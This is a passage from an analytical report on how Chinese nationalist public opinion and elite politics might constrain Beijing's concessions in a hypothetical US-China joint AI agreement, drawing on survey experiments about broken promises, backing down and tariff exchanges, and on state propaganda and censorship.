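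Li and Chen also found that Party members punished the government less than other people did (6.3 points compared with 11), which they take as a reason to doubt that regime insiders hold Chinese leaders to account. This evidence is weak because only 161 Party members read the version in which China stayed out, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ordinary Party members, who number in the tens of millions, also have little in common with the few hundred people who could remove Xi Jinping.

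Respondents aged 30 and over punished the government by 14 points, and younger respondents by about 5. Li and Chen suggest that the patriotic education campaign made young people less critical. If so, the campaign was better at teaching loyalty to the government than at teaching people to demand toughness from it. But younger people may also care less about empty threats in other countries' wars.

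### Broken promises

The invasion story suits the United States better than China, which officially opposes intervening in other countries' conflicts. Li and Chen therefore wrote a more realistic story for their third wave, which surveyed 2,114 people in May 2015. In it, the United Nations had voted to send peacekeepers to a conflict zone. One group read that China stayed neutral, a second that it promised troops and sent them, a third that it promised troops but never sent them, and a fourth that it sent them but withdrew them midway. The mission failed in every version.

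Keeping the promise to send troops did not increase disapproval, even though the mission failed. Never sending the troops raised disapproval by 7 points, and withdrawing them raised it by 10. On average across the two kinds of broken promise, disapproval rose from roughly 16 percent to 25 percent, so about three-quarters of the people who read about one still didn't disapprove.

Li and Chen asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Of the 256 usable explanations from people who disapproved of a broken promise, 62 percent were about China's international reputation and credibility, 19 percent were about its security and economic interests, and 13 percent were about a duty to help. Among people who disapproved when China had made no promise, 58 percent cited duty. Concern about reputation therefore seems to be a response to the broken promise itself, not just a general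 complaint about Chinese foreign policy.

Li and Chen asked all respondents whether countries need to keep their commitments, and 78 percent said that they must and that reputation matters greatly. This figure deserves less weight because few people will tell a researcher that countries should break their word.

The people who objected on grounds of reputation worried that China would look unreliable rather than submissive. The same people might object if Beijing withdrew from a joint AI project, which could help the project survive once Beijing had signed up. But a UN peacekeeping mission does not suggest that foreigners are dictating to China, whereas an AI agreement might. Nationalists who found such an agreement humiliating might believe that leaving it would improve China's reputation.

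### Bluster and patience

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China on the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. They varied what respondents read about the government's statements, then asked respondents whether they approved of the government's performance.

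People disapproved more when the government did nothing after explicitly threatening to use force, which agrees with Li and Chen's result. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government also didn't act on. For example, a government would probably lose support if it promised to sink any ship that crossed a line and then let one cross, but it might gain some if it warned of "serious consequences" and did nothing.

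Snyder and Borghard argued that leaders prefer vague threats because they can retreat from them. Weiss and Dafoe's result suggests that Chinese leaders have an additional reason, which is that the public approves of vague threats. An American negotiator should therefore not treat angry statements from Beijing as evidence that its leaders can no longer compromise. They may have chosen words that win that approval without committing them to anything.

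Weiss and Dafoe also found two messages that raised approval. One was a promise of future success to justify present restraint. A leader might say, for example, that China is growing stronger every year and can wait. The other was a reminder of the injustices that China had suffered from foreign powers.

The second result is surprising because critics could also use the national humiliation narrative against a weak government. People may rally behind their government when the government itself reminds them of old injuries. But in a territorial dispute, the government is still opposing a foreign country, even if patiently. If it were letting American inspectors into a data centre, a reminder of the foreign troops who entered Beijing in 1900 might turn people against it.

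Self-censorship could have affected these answers, and Weiss and Dafoe take up in an appendix whether it made their effects look smaller.

### Reasons for backing down

A leader who has already decided to retreat still has to explain why. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested several explanations in a 2015 survey experiment. Their scenario was a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They compared approval of a leader who made concessions with approval of a leader who made them under one of five conditions:

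1. He pledged to use economic sanctions against Japan instead of force.
2. He said that China was by nature a peaceful country.
3. He pointed to the damage that a conflict would do to China's development.
4. He accepted mediation by the United Nations.
5. He backed down in the face of American military threats.

The first four all raised approval above the baseline. The fifth lowered it, especially among nationalists and people with hawkish views.

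In each of the first four cases, the leader can claim that he chose restraint. Sanctions let him keep punishing Japan. Appealing to China's peaceful identity lets him present the retreat as a national virtue, and a patriot would find it awkward to argue that China is not peaceful. Mediation lets him give way to an institution in which China has a veto, rather than to Japan. A leader who has visibly given in to the US Navy can't offer any of these explanations.

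Other evidence suggests that Chinese people care about the harm conflict could cause. In a survey by Andrew Chubb, described in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), when the question raised the possibility of harm, support for sending troops fell by 13 points in the dispute with Japan and 14 points in the South China Sea.

Quek and Johnston conclude that American threats may tie Chinese leaders' hands even more tightly, if public opinion constrains those leaders in the first place. Their experiment supports the claim about approval, but it can't test that condition. Raising approval above the baseline also doesn't make a retreat popular. If 30 percent of people approve of an unexplained concession and 42 percent approve when the UN mediates, mediation has helped a great deal but most people still don't approve. (These figures are invented.)

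Chinese people are not unusual in accepting excuses of this kind. *To war or not to war*, an online experiment in Japan in December 2021, used a scenario in which Japan had lost a disputed island to China. The Japanese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by citing the danger of war or the likely casualties, by accepting UN mediation, or by going to an international court. So publicly acknowledging the danger of war can help a leader, even though giving in to a particular country's threat hurts him.

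In later experiments, reported in *Untying Hands* (2022), Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong found that an opponent could reduce the public backlash against a leader who backs down by offering reassurance, appealing to shared norms, or making a threat of its own. Threats therefore don't always backfire. American threats may be unusually damaging in China because so many people there already believe that Washington wants to contain their country, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference between these findings and earlier ones.

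Public reaction also depends on what the other government says afterwards. Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, ran an experiment in China during the trade war and found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting it as a win. A similar claim of victory by the United States could undermine that effort, even if the United States was the country backing down. An American president who told a rally that he had beaten China in the AI talks might therefore make the agreement harder for Beijing to defend at home.

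*Managing Nationalism* (Chan and Quek 2024) tested arguments that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made respondents more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they didn't change how respondents felt about it. The arguments worked less well on highly patriotic respondents, unless it was clear to them that the government was trying to persuade them. For this group, knowing what the government wanted may have mattered more than the argument.

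### Trading tariff cuts

In all of these experiments, the Chinese government either fails to do something or gives something up. A joint AI project would instead involve an exchange, and the closest evidence on exchanges comes from *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung 2026).

In April and May 2023, researchers surveyed 1,601 Chinese citizens and 1,913 Americans, using samples meant to match each country's population by sex, age, ethnicity and region. Respondents imagined that it was 2025 and that the two countries were fighting a costly trade war. One country then removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country responded by removing tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or by removing none. The researchers randomly chose which country moved first and how the other responded.

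Respondents then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation. Quek and Yeung deliberately left the leader and the government out of this question because of the political climate in China. The table gives the percentage of Chinese respondents who approved:

| | Second country cuts $150 billion | Cuts $100 billion | Cuts $50 billion | Cuts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
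| **US moves first, China responds** | 79 | 77 | 84 | 70 |
| **China moves first, US responds** | 76 | 76 | 67 | 63 |

When the United States cut tariffs first, between 77 and 84 percent of Chinese respondents approved of China cutting its own in return. This suggests that nationalism does not rule out compromise, but 70 percent also approved when China accepted the American cut and gave nothing back.

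Chinese respondents clearly preferred the half-sized cut to refusal, by 14 points. The matching cut was only 7 points more popular than refusal, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time if people had no real preference. These results only partly support Quek and Yeung's claim that Chinese respondents always preferred to reciprocate. Most respondents seem to have been willing to accept either a deal or a refusal. If the public feels the same way, the government has considerable freedom.

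When China moved first, people cared more about the response. Approval was 76 percent if the United States matched the Chinese cut, 67 percent if it returned only half, and 63 percent if it returned nothing. The difference between half and nothing could easily be due to chance. Quek and Yeung suggest that people judge a response by whether it matches what their own country gave, and pay little attention to the exact amount.

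The result most relevant to a junior role is the 9-point fall in Chinese approval when the United States returned only half of what China gave, because China gives more than it receives. The fall is not large, and two-thirds of respondents still approved. The evidence is also fairly thin. Only about 200 Chinese respondents read each version, so each figure in the table has a margin of error of around 6 points, and with so many possible comparisons, a few will look meaningful by chance. Americans reacted more strongly in the reverse case. Their approval fell from 79 percent to 63 when China returned only half of what the United States had given.

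Quek and Yeung classified people as nationalists if they said that their country was much better than others. In both countries, nationalists generally supported their country's policy whichever way it responded, contrary to what the constraint argument would predict. The other respondents disapproved when their country gave nothing in return. Chinese Party members also supported the policy in every version.

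This could mean that Chinese nationalists trust their government to make deals. It could also mean that some people approve of anything described as China's policy. When asked why, one of the few respondents who disapproved wrote, "Because China's solution is correct every time." If people answer like this, researchers will have trouble detecting anger at the government, however carefully they randomise the stories.

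The experiment also had no version in which both countries kept their tariffs, so it can't show whether Chinese people prefer a deal to a continuing standoff. And tariff cuts are unusually easy to exchange, because a Chinese reader can see at once that $100 billion on each side is an equal trade, and Beijing can restore a tariff in a week. It's much harder to say what Washington would have to give in return for the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

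### Threats and exchanges

These experiments suggest that how a concession comes about may matter as much as what Beijing concedes. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, people, especially nationalists, disapproved of a retreat under American military threats. In Quek and Yeung's, large majorities accepted concessions to the United States as part of an exchange, and nationalists were no obstacle.

Washington could threaten to cut off all remaining chip sales unless Beijing admitted inspectors, or it could lift some of its existing chip controls first and ask Beijing to admit inspectors in return. The inspectors would have the same powers either way, but the second approach would let Chinese officials describe the agreement as a fair trade. In the trade experiment, approval was 77 to 79 percent in both China and the United States when the United States made the first cut and China responded with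 an equal or larger one.

However, no one has tested this contrast directly, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways for anyone to be confident that the threat caused the different results. One involved Japan and a possible war, while the other involved American tariffs, and the surveys were eight years apart. Quek and Johnston measured approval of a leader, while Quek and Yeung asked about the country's handling of the situation, which is safer to criticise and perhaps easier to approve of. Territory may also matter more to people than trade.

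Real negotiations tend to mix threats with exchanges. If Washington offered to relax chip controls that it had imposed a few years earlier, American officials might see a generous first move, while a Chinese nationalist might think the United States was bargaining with something it had taken from China. The trade-war experiment avoided this problem because respondents were told that both countries had imposed tariffs, but not which country had done so first.

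A history of broken agreements could also undermine an exchange. Quek and Yeung cite an experiment by Schweinberger (2022) in which both Chinese and American respondents were less supportive of trade cooperation when told that the other country had a poor record of keeping its trade promises. Critics of an AI agreement in either country would have many broken promises to cite.

It would also be hard to win American support for equal terms. In August 2018, Quek and Yeung asked 435 Americans about removing import limits on China, a policy that would benefit both countries. Support fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when respondents learned that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more. Among another 415 Americans, who read about an unnamed country, the same information reduced support by only 0.29 points. American voters may therefore be especially opposed to the terms that would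 most reassure Chinese nationalists.

### From disapproval to pressure

Disapproval in a survey can hurt a Chinese leader only if people act on it or someone in the leadership notices. Unlike most researchers, Li and Chen asked respondents what they would do.

In the first wave, respondents who disapproved of the government's conduct chose from a short list of options. About 52 percent said they would forward posts online, 23 percent would write their own comments, and 24 percent would do nothing. The list probably encouraged people to choose online activity, because the only other options were "others" and doing nothing.

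In the third wave, Li and Chen let everyone answer in their own words what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. The answers were more resigned:

| Response | All respondents (2,063) | Those who had disapproved in the experiment (427) |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 40% | 36% |
| **The state is doing fine** | 15% | 7% |
| **Complain on social media** | 17% | 23% |
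| **Discuss it with friends** | 14% | 17% |
| **Complain to the government** | 11% | 14% |
| **Protest** | 2% | 4% |

One person planned to "take a shower and go to bed". Others would write to the foreign ministry or contact a delegate to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

Even the 2 percent who mentioned protest may not have meant street protest. The Chinese phrase that Li and Chen quote as an example, *tichu kangyi*, usually means to lodge a protest, as a foreign ministry does when it summons an ambassador. Ten of the 67 Party members without a university degree gave this answer, a far higher share than in any other group. Li and Chen suggest that insiders may be less afraid of repression, but these members may have meant a formal complaint. The result could also be chance, since it rests on only ten people.

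Even if only a small share of citizens protest, the crowd can be large. The broken peacekeeping promise raised disapproval by about 9 points, and 4 percent of people who disapproved mentioned protest. Multiplying the two gives about 0.35 percent of adults, or 35,000 people in a city with 10 million adults. This figure is not a reliable forecast of turnout, because most people who say in a survey that they would protest have not yet faced pressure from the police.

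Li and Chen argue that leaders have reason to worry about complaints on social media, because online anger can spread and help people organise. They also note that half of the Party members with degrees, the respondents who most resemble the elite, said they would express their dissatisfaction in some way. They call this tentative evidence that audience costs matter in China, but acknowledge that they don't know how leaders interpret or respond to public disapproval.

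Researchers have tested whether public opinion influences leaders in democracies by running experiments on politicians and military officers. According to Quek and Yeung's review, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it, and British MPs who saw polling on their country's military presence in the South China Sea moved closer to the public's view. American military officers were less likely to recommend force when the public opposed it. An equivalent study in China would need members of the Central Committee to take part, which is unlikely.

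There is some evidence that Chinese officials respond to ordinary people. Quek and Yeung cite a field experiment in which local governments answered demands citizens made online. But a town government risks very little by dealing with a complaint about rubbish collection, so the experiment is weak evidence that the Politburo would turn down an agreement with Washington because people might dislike it.

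The experiments therefore provide good evidence that some Chinese people disapprove of empty threats and broken promises, and that giving in to American threats is especially unpopular. They provide only weak evidence that the public would punish a leader, because most of the actions respondents said they would take were no stronger than online criticism, the lowest grade of backlash. They provide no direct evidence that leaders change policy in response.

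### An experiment on a joint AI project

None of these experiments asked about AI, foreign inspectors or a smaller vote. Researchers could do so with the same methods. Each respondent would read that China and the United States had agreed to develop advanced AI together, and the story would randomly vary three features:

- **China's vote.** It is equal to the American vote, or it is 20 percent against an American 55 percent.
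- **The checks.** There are none, or there are computing meters or foreign inspectors, either in both countries or in China alone. This makes five versions.
- **How Beijing came to agree.** The story gives no reason, or says that Washington first lifted some of its chip restrictions, or says that Washington threatened to cut off all remaining chip sales.

This gives 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 versions, so in a survey of 3,600, 120 people would read each one. The researchers could pool the versions rather than compare such small groups. To measure the effect of a smaller vote, they could compare the 1,800 people who read about it with the 1,800 who read about an equal vote, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Comparing inspectors in both countries with inspectors in China alone would use 1,440 people, with a margin of about 5 points.

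Another 400 people should read that Beijing refused to join and the United States went ahead with other partners. Without this group, researchers might find that 45 percent of people disapproved of the agreement without learning that 50 percent would have disapproved of staying out.

The main question could be Quek and Yeung's, about how the country handled the situation. To measure something closer to punishment, the researchers could add a list experiment with a sensitive statement such as "I would lose respect for officials who agreed to this". List experiments are imprecise, so this part would need several thousand more people and should cover only two or three versions of the story. To record a small action as well as opinions, the researchers could also offer respondents a link to the foreign ministry's public message board and count the clicks, without recording who clicked.

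Negotiators could use the results to decide which terms are worth arguing over. If inspectors in both countries were almost as unpopular as inspectors in China alone, the main objection would be to having foreigners on Chinese sites, and American reciprocity would help little. If only one-sided inspections were unpopular, Washington could reduce the opposition by opening its own laboratories, though it has so far shown no wish to do so. If the chip threat lowered approval more than the smaller vote did, American officials would have a reason to be more careful about how they asked.

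A Chinese survey firm might well refuse to run this experiment, particularly while the two governments were negotiating. Researchers could instead ask about a less sensitive project, such as a joint vaccine laboratory with foreign inspectors. That would test how people feel about inspection and unequal votes, but not their fear of falling behind in a technology that both governments treat as a source of military power.

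## How far can the leadership steer nationalist opinion, and has Xi Jinping more room than his predecessors?

In surveys and experiments, researchers treat nationalist opinion as something Chinese leaders have to face, but those leaders also help create it. The Party runs the schools, controls the news and can order any website to delete a post. If it could calm people as easily as it angers them, nationalism would constrain it very little, because it could defuse any public anger that Chinese negotiators complained of.

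### Keeping it quiet

The simplest way to avoid anger over a concession is not to announce it. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. India quickly announced that twenty of its men had died. China gave no figure for eight months, then said it had lost four. By then the two armies had begun to pull back from another part of the border. During those eight months, Chinese nationalists had no public funerals to rally around. A court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months for suggesting that the real number was higher.

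Secrecy is harder when the other government wants publicity. After Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the White House published photographs of Xi laughing at a sheet of paper in Trump's hand. Chinese official outlets did not release them, according to ABP Live's *Why Images Of Xi Laughing During Talks With Trump Will Not Be*. Its explanation, that a laughing Xi would look less authoritative at home, is a guess. But the episode illustrates how an American president can publicize any secret Chinese concession whenever he likes.

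### Deleting posts and drowning them out

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left up a good deal of criticism of the government and concentrated on deleting posts that might bring people together offline. Nationalists can therefore often call the foreign ministry weak, but they can't use their posts to organize a protest.

Christopher Cairns and Allen Carlson (2016), in *Real-world Islands in a Social Media Sea*, studied the microblogging site Weibo during the 2012 islands dispute with Japan. They found that censorship tightened and loosened during the crisis, and that nationalists attacked the Chinese government as well as Japan. Officials evidently had some control over how much anger people saw. But whenever they let people denounce Japan, some users also learned how many others thought their own government was weak.

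If a subject spreads too fast to delete, officials can distract from it by flooding discussions with unrelated cheerful posts, as Stevens (2025) describes in *Gripped by Fear*. King and his colleagues estimated that government employees write about 448 million posts a year for purposes like this.

Censorship that people notice can backfire. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when Beijing suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many Chinese users installed software to get around the block, which also let them reach other forbidden sites. A government that wanted to hide the terms of an agreement would do better to delete discussion of them before many people noticed it.

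### Turning up the heat

Chinese media routinely publish hostile stories about rival countries, not only during crises. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* uses more than 800,000 Weibo posts from five news outlets, up to July 2022. In most months before 2020, between a quarter and a half of the state-owned outlets' posts about foreign countries were negative about Western democracies. At Guancha.cn, a private site that closely follows the official ideology, the share was above half in almost every month, and usually above three-quarters after the pandemic began.

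In an experiment from the same study, some Chinese respondents read a state-media post about chaos in the United States. The post lowered their opinion of democracy but didn't significantly raise their opinion of China's system. If this is typical, hostile coverage makes people warier of America without making them more loyal to the Party when it has to compromise.

Wang and Hsu (2025), in *The enemy behind the scenes*, examined whether the Party can use dislike of America to win support for a policy on another issue. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was awkward for Beijing because fewer than half of Chinese respondents in a 2018 survey had called Russia a friend, and Chinese schools teach that states must respect each other's territory. State media blamed the war on the United States for expanding NATO. The Communist Youth League also began commemorating the victims of the 1999 US bombing of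 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade more than two months before the anniversary.

Wang and Hsu surveyed 1,000 people online in March 2022 and 500 of them again in November. People who read more state media in March had become more inclined to blame the United States by November, and people who blamed the United States more in March had become more supportive of Russia's war. Wang and Hsu found no sign of the reverse, that supporters of Russia were turning to state media.

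They call this strong evidence that the propaganda worked, but the effect was tiny. They estimate that people who read state media every day blame America 0.4 points more, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who never read it. That difference predicts only 0.06 points more support for the war, on a scale from 0 to 8. Support in the whole sample barely moved, from 81 to 82 percent. Propaganda may have persuaded many people before March, when the war was already in its third week, but the survey can't show this.

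Blaming America increased support for the war most among less nationalistic people, perhaps because committed nationalists had already made up their minds. Such blame is a convenient way to defend a policy the public might doubt, but it would be of little use for defending an agreement with America.

### Harsh words, cautious policy

A government can run loud propaganda without wanting a fight. In July 2016 an international tribunal in The Hague ruled in favor of the Philippines, finding that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. Beijing had boycotted the case and could have played down the defeat, but state media denounced the ruling for weeks. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, circulated a map with a slogan saying that China could not lose a single dot of it.

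Andrew Chubb and Frances Yaping Wang examined this case in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (2023). According to Wang and Hsu's summary of the paper's typology, a government that publicises a foreign dispute may be trying to mobilise support, pacify people who are angrier than it would like, divert attention from domestic problems, or send a signal abroad.

The events of 2016 fit more than one of these aims. China showed a film about its claims on a screen in Times Square, clearly for foreigners. At home, state media criticized people who picketed KFC branches as a symbol of America. Beijing seized no new reefs, and in October Xi welcomed the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, to China. We would expect this mix of harsh words and cautious policy if officials were trying to pacify the public, and it is consistent with the experimental finding that Chinese people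 approve of bluster.

Beijing was also lucky that Duterte wanted Chinese investment and set the ruling aside, so Chinese officials never had to defend a concession. Such a campaign would be harder to run alongside an agreement that included a visible Chinese concession.

### When the message reverses

The pandemic provides the best evidence of what happens when Chinese propaganda changes direction. For almost three years state media praised the "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and mass testing. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against it, some holding up blank sheets of paper, and in early December the government dropped nearly all the restrictions. State media began comparing the virus to flu.

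Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people that month. Respondents read real extracts from Xinhua, the state news agency. Two groups read only a December message supporting reopening, while two others first read a November message supporting zero-COVID. In each pair, one group read "soft" messages that cited medical experts and the other read "hard" ones full of slogans and commands. A fifth group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter.

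No version improved people's opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic. On a seven-point scale, those who read the two contradictory expert messages rated it 0.16 points lower than the astronomy readers, who averaged 5.13. But people who read only the reopening message became more favourable to reopening, by 0.25 points if it was soft and 0.17 if it was hard. The Party could increase support for the new policy, or at least people's willingness to express it, without getting credit for the change.

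The fall in the government's rating is small. Yang and Zhu compared four groups with the astronomy readers. If none of the messages had any effect, at least one difference this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. They also didn't survey the same people again, so the disappointment may have passed quickly.

Among people shown the hard messages, those who read a call from Xi for unwavering commitment to zero-COVID, and then an equally forceful order to reopen, became less willing to protest against a local lockdown. Yang and Zhu suggest that contradicting itself so openly makes a government look powerful. People who read only the order to reopen were no less willing to protest, and became more likely to think the state would see a protest as rightful, because Beijing now seemed to be on the protesters' side. Nationalists could likewise quote a firm statement from Beijing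 against any official who seemed to depart from it.

A concession to the United States could be harder to justify to the public than reopening was, because reopening gave the protesters of 2022 what they had asked for and a concession would go against what nationalists want. It could also be easier, because Wang and Hsu argue that propaganda is more persuasive on foreign affairs, where ordinary people have so little experience to check it against. Lockdowns had affected almost everyone, and people could compare official claims with what they saw in their own street.

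### Commentators who run ahead

Nationalists can also go further than officials want. In the summer of 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was planning to visit Taiwan. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, suggested that China could shoot down her plane if American fighters escorted it. She landed safely, and many Chinese internet users complained that their government had been all talk. A foreign ministry spokeswoman praised the public for being rational patriots, and the army began large exercises around the island. The backlash never went beyond online criticism and soon faded, though the exercises may have helped to contain it. No senior official seems to have lost his job over it.

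In June 2024 a man with a knife attacked a Japanese mother and child at a bus stop in Suzhou and killed a Chinese woman who tried to stop him. Stevens reports that some internet users called her a traitor. The usually strident *Global Times* condemned them, and the authorities required platforms to issue statements against extreme nationalism. In September another man killed a ten-year-old Japanese boy in Shenzhen, shortly after a widely watched video had called for his school to be expelled from China. The authorities did not publish enough about the attackers' motives to show how far online hatred had influenced them.

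Stevens also cites *Nikkei* research suggesting that ordinary nationalists now start more of the campaigns against people accused of insulting China than state-linked accounts do. Officials can usually end these campaigns but don't always decide when they start. They can silence even Hu Xijin, who has some 25 million Weibo followers and stopped posting in July 2024 after he misjudged the official line on private business.

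### The price of old messages

Years of hostile messages may make a later compromise harder to defend. People who have learned since primary school that America wants to keep China down will want to know why their government suddenly trusts it, and any official who says the danger was exaggerated is admitting that the Party misled them. A man protesting outside the Japanese embassy in 2012 told *The Guardian* that the government had taught people at school to be anti-Japanese, and that telling them to stop now would be "like slapping their own mouths."

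How serious this lock-in is depends on how long the effects of propaganda last. Suppose each year of hostile coverage adds 3 percentage points to the share of people who would oppose a deal with Washington, and a fifth of the accumulated effect wears off every year. After ten years the effect is about 13 points. If the hostile coverage then stops, it falls to about 7 points within three years. But if only a twentieth wears off each year, the effect after ten years is 24 points, and three years of silence reduce it only to about 21. (All these figures are invented.)

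Researchers know little about how quickly public opinion actually changes. In an experiment by Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao (2022), Chinese television dramas and news clips increased resentment of Japan for up to a week, but this is almost no evidence of what twelve years of schooling does. Surveys of opinion about the United States suggest that feelings can soften fairly quickly. Wang and Hsu cite a survey figure of 75 percent holding a negative view of the country around 2021. Only a third did in the Carter Center's survey of September 2024, although it offered a neutral answer that the earlier survey may not have included.

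Mao managed a much sharper reversal. Chinese people had heard for two decades that American imperialism was their worst enemy when Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971. Mao received President Nixon the following February. The Party explained the change in internal briefings, and no mass opposition appeared. However, anyone who objected in 1972 risked much worse than the censorship online critics face today, and had no internet to find others who agreed. Mao's success shows that anti-American propaganda does not automatically lock leaders into hostility, but Xi governs people who are much better informed.

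### Quiet streets since 2012

No protests against a foreign country under Xi have approached the scale of those in September 2012. People picketed KFC restaurants in 2016, and in early 2017 small crowds gathered outside shops belonging to Lotte, a South Korean company that had given up land for an American missile-defence system. Officials did more damage to Lotte than the crowds did, by closing dozens of its stores under fire-safety rules. In 2023 state media spent months warning about Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. When the release began, Chinese callers harassed Japanese businesses, but there were no mass marches.

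The dispute with Japan that began in November 2025 was a stronger test. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using Japanese forces. Beijing advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, stopped imports of Japanese seafood, and in January restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Chinese venues cancelled Japanese concerts and state media attacked Takaichi for weeks, but news reports described nothing like the marches of 2012.

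Beijing wanted to look unyielding, which in Weiss's theory is a reason to allow protests, but it apparently chose not to use them. Its trade and travel measures may have sent a strong enough signal. Or its leaders may have thought protests too dangerous, with youth unemployment high and the blank-paper protests only three years in the past. That explanation would also fit Weiss's theory.

The American organisation Freedom House has recorded thousands of protests in China since 2022, many about unpaid wages and unfinished flats, so the lack of street protests against Japan doesn't show that people are too frightened to protest about anything. Nor does it show that they have stopped caring about Japan. Local officials can settle a wage dispute with money, but they can do nothing about a speech in Tokyo, and a march about national honour could spread to other cities overnight.

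Without recent crowds to point to, Xi's diplomats will struggle to convince Americans that a concession would fill the streets.

### Who could still punish Xi

If the public can rarely punish Xi directly, more depends on whether other elites can, and he has weakened them. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, became Party leader in 2002, but Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, for two more years. Xi took both posts on the same day in 2012. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022 Xi began a third term as Party leader and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, with his allies.

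He has also removed many people he had promoted. His foreign minister, Qin Gang, and his defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost their jobs in 2023. The Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022, only Xi and the head of military discipline, Zhang Shengmin, had avoided removal or investigation by the end of that month.

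Outsiders disagree about whether purges on this scale show that Xi is strong or afraid. Only a powerful leader could arrest his most senior general, but he would have less reason to do so if he trusted the army. The published accusations concern corruption and disloyalty. No general has been publicly accused of opposing Xi for being soft on foreigners, so the purges are poor evidence of how much nationalism constrains him.

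Four groups could still make trouble for him:

| | What it could do | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | Back a rival, or warn that a foreign agreement endangers military secrets | Purges, political officers in every unit, and officers' distrust of one another |
| **Security services** | Fail to warn Xi of a plot, or leak embarrassing terms | Xi has put long-standing associates in charge |
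| **Ministries** | Delay an agreement, or write rules that empty it of content | Their officials' careers depend on the Party leadership |
| **Technology firms** | Lobby against an agreement, or cooperate as little as possible | They have no political base, and the state can ruin them |

Only the military and the security services could plausibly help to remove Xi. Khrushchev's opponents needed the KGB, and a Chinese plotter would need at least some of the people who guard the leadership and monitor its phone calls. Ministries and companies are weaker but could still cause an agreement to fail. The government showed its power over companies in November 2020, when it stopped the share sale of the payments firm Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators.

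Retired leaders have also lost influence. Party elders helped force out Hu Yaobang in 1987. In 2022, attendants led a frail Hu Jintao out of the closing session of a Party congress on camera, and Jiang died a few weeks later.

### Freer, or more exposed?

One view is that all this gives Xi more room to compromise than Jiang or Hu had. A rival who wanted to call him weak would struggle to find colleagues willing to listen. In Weeks's terms, China would have moved from a machine towards rule by a less accountable boss. Xi can also tell newspapers, ministries and generals to publicly support an agreement and expect them to comply.

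The opposite view is that Xi has more to lose because he has made national revival his own cause. He adopted "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" as his central slogan within weeks of taking office, and the Party promises to achieve it by 2049. Hu Jintao could let colleagues share the blame for an unpopular decision, but Xi has taken credit for so much that he would find it harder to blame a minister for a humiliating agreement with the United States.

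The end of zero-COVID is the closest thing to a test of these views. Xi had told the head of the World Health Organization in January 2020 that he was personally directing the response to the virus, and the Party described zero-COVID as his policy. He still abandoned it within days of the largest political protests in decades. A great many people died in the following weeks, but he kept his office and his allies. Stevens reads the episode as evidence that public opinion matters in China, and the timing supports him, but the reversal could also be explained by the weak economy and by the virus spreading too fast for lockdowns to contain. The comparison with foreign policy is also imperfect, because a concession to foreigners might anger people, such as army officers, who had no strong opinion about COVID controls.

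Suppose a leader like Hu had a 2 percent chance of being punished for a concession, and Xi's control of the Party cuts that to 0.5 percent. Xi's identification with national rejuvenation would then have to quadruple his risk to leave him no freer than Hu. So large an effect seems unlikely. But nobody can measure either effect, and the answer may change as Xi, who is 73, approaches the 2027 Party congress without an obvious successor.

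Xi's power may also affect what he hears about public opinion. Susan Shirk argued in *Overreach* (2022) that his subordinates compete to prove their loyalty by carrying out his wishes to excess. Such officials are unlikely to report that the public would welcome a compromise unless they think he wants one, so he could have more room than his predecessors without knowing it.

### The hug in Shenzhen

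Xi's three meetings with Trump in 2026 offer some evidence of how much friendliness towards America he thinks his audience will accept. Before the first, in Beijing in May, Trump predicted a "big, fat hug", but Xi sent his vice-president to the airport. State media were warmer. Financial Express' *How Chinese media covered Trump’s visit after nine years?* reports that Xinhua recalled the two leaders' walk through the Forbidden City in 2017 and called dialogue between them the anchor of the relationship. The state broadcaster CGTN also called for stable relations, though its audience is mainly foreign.

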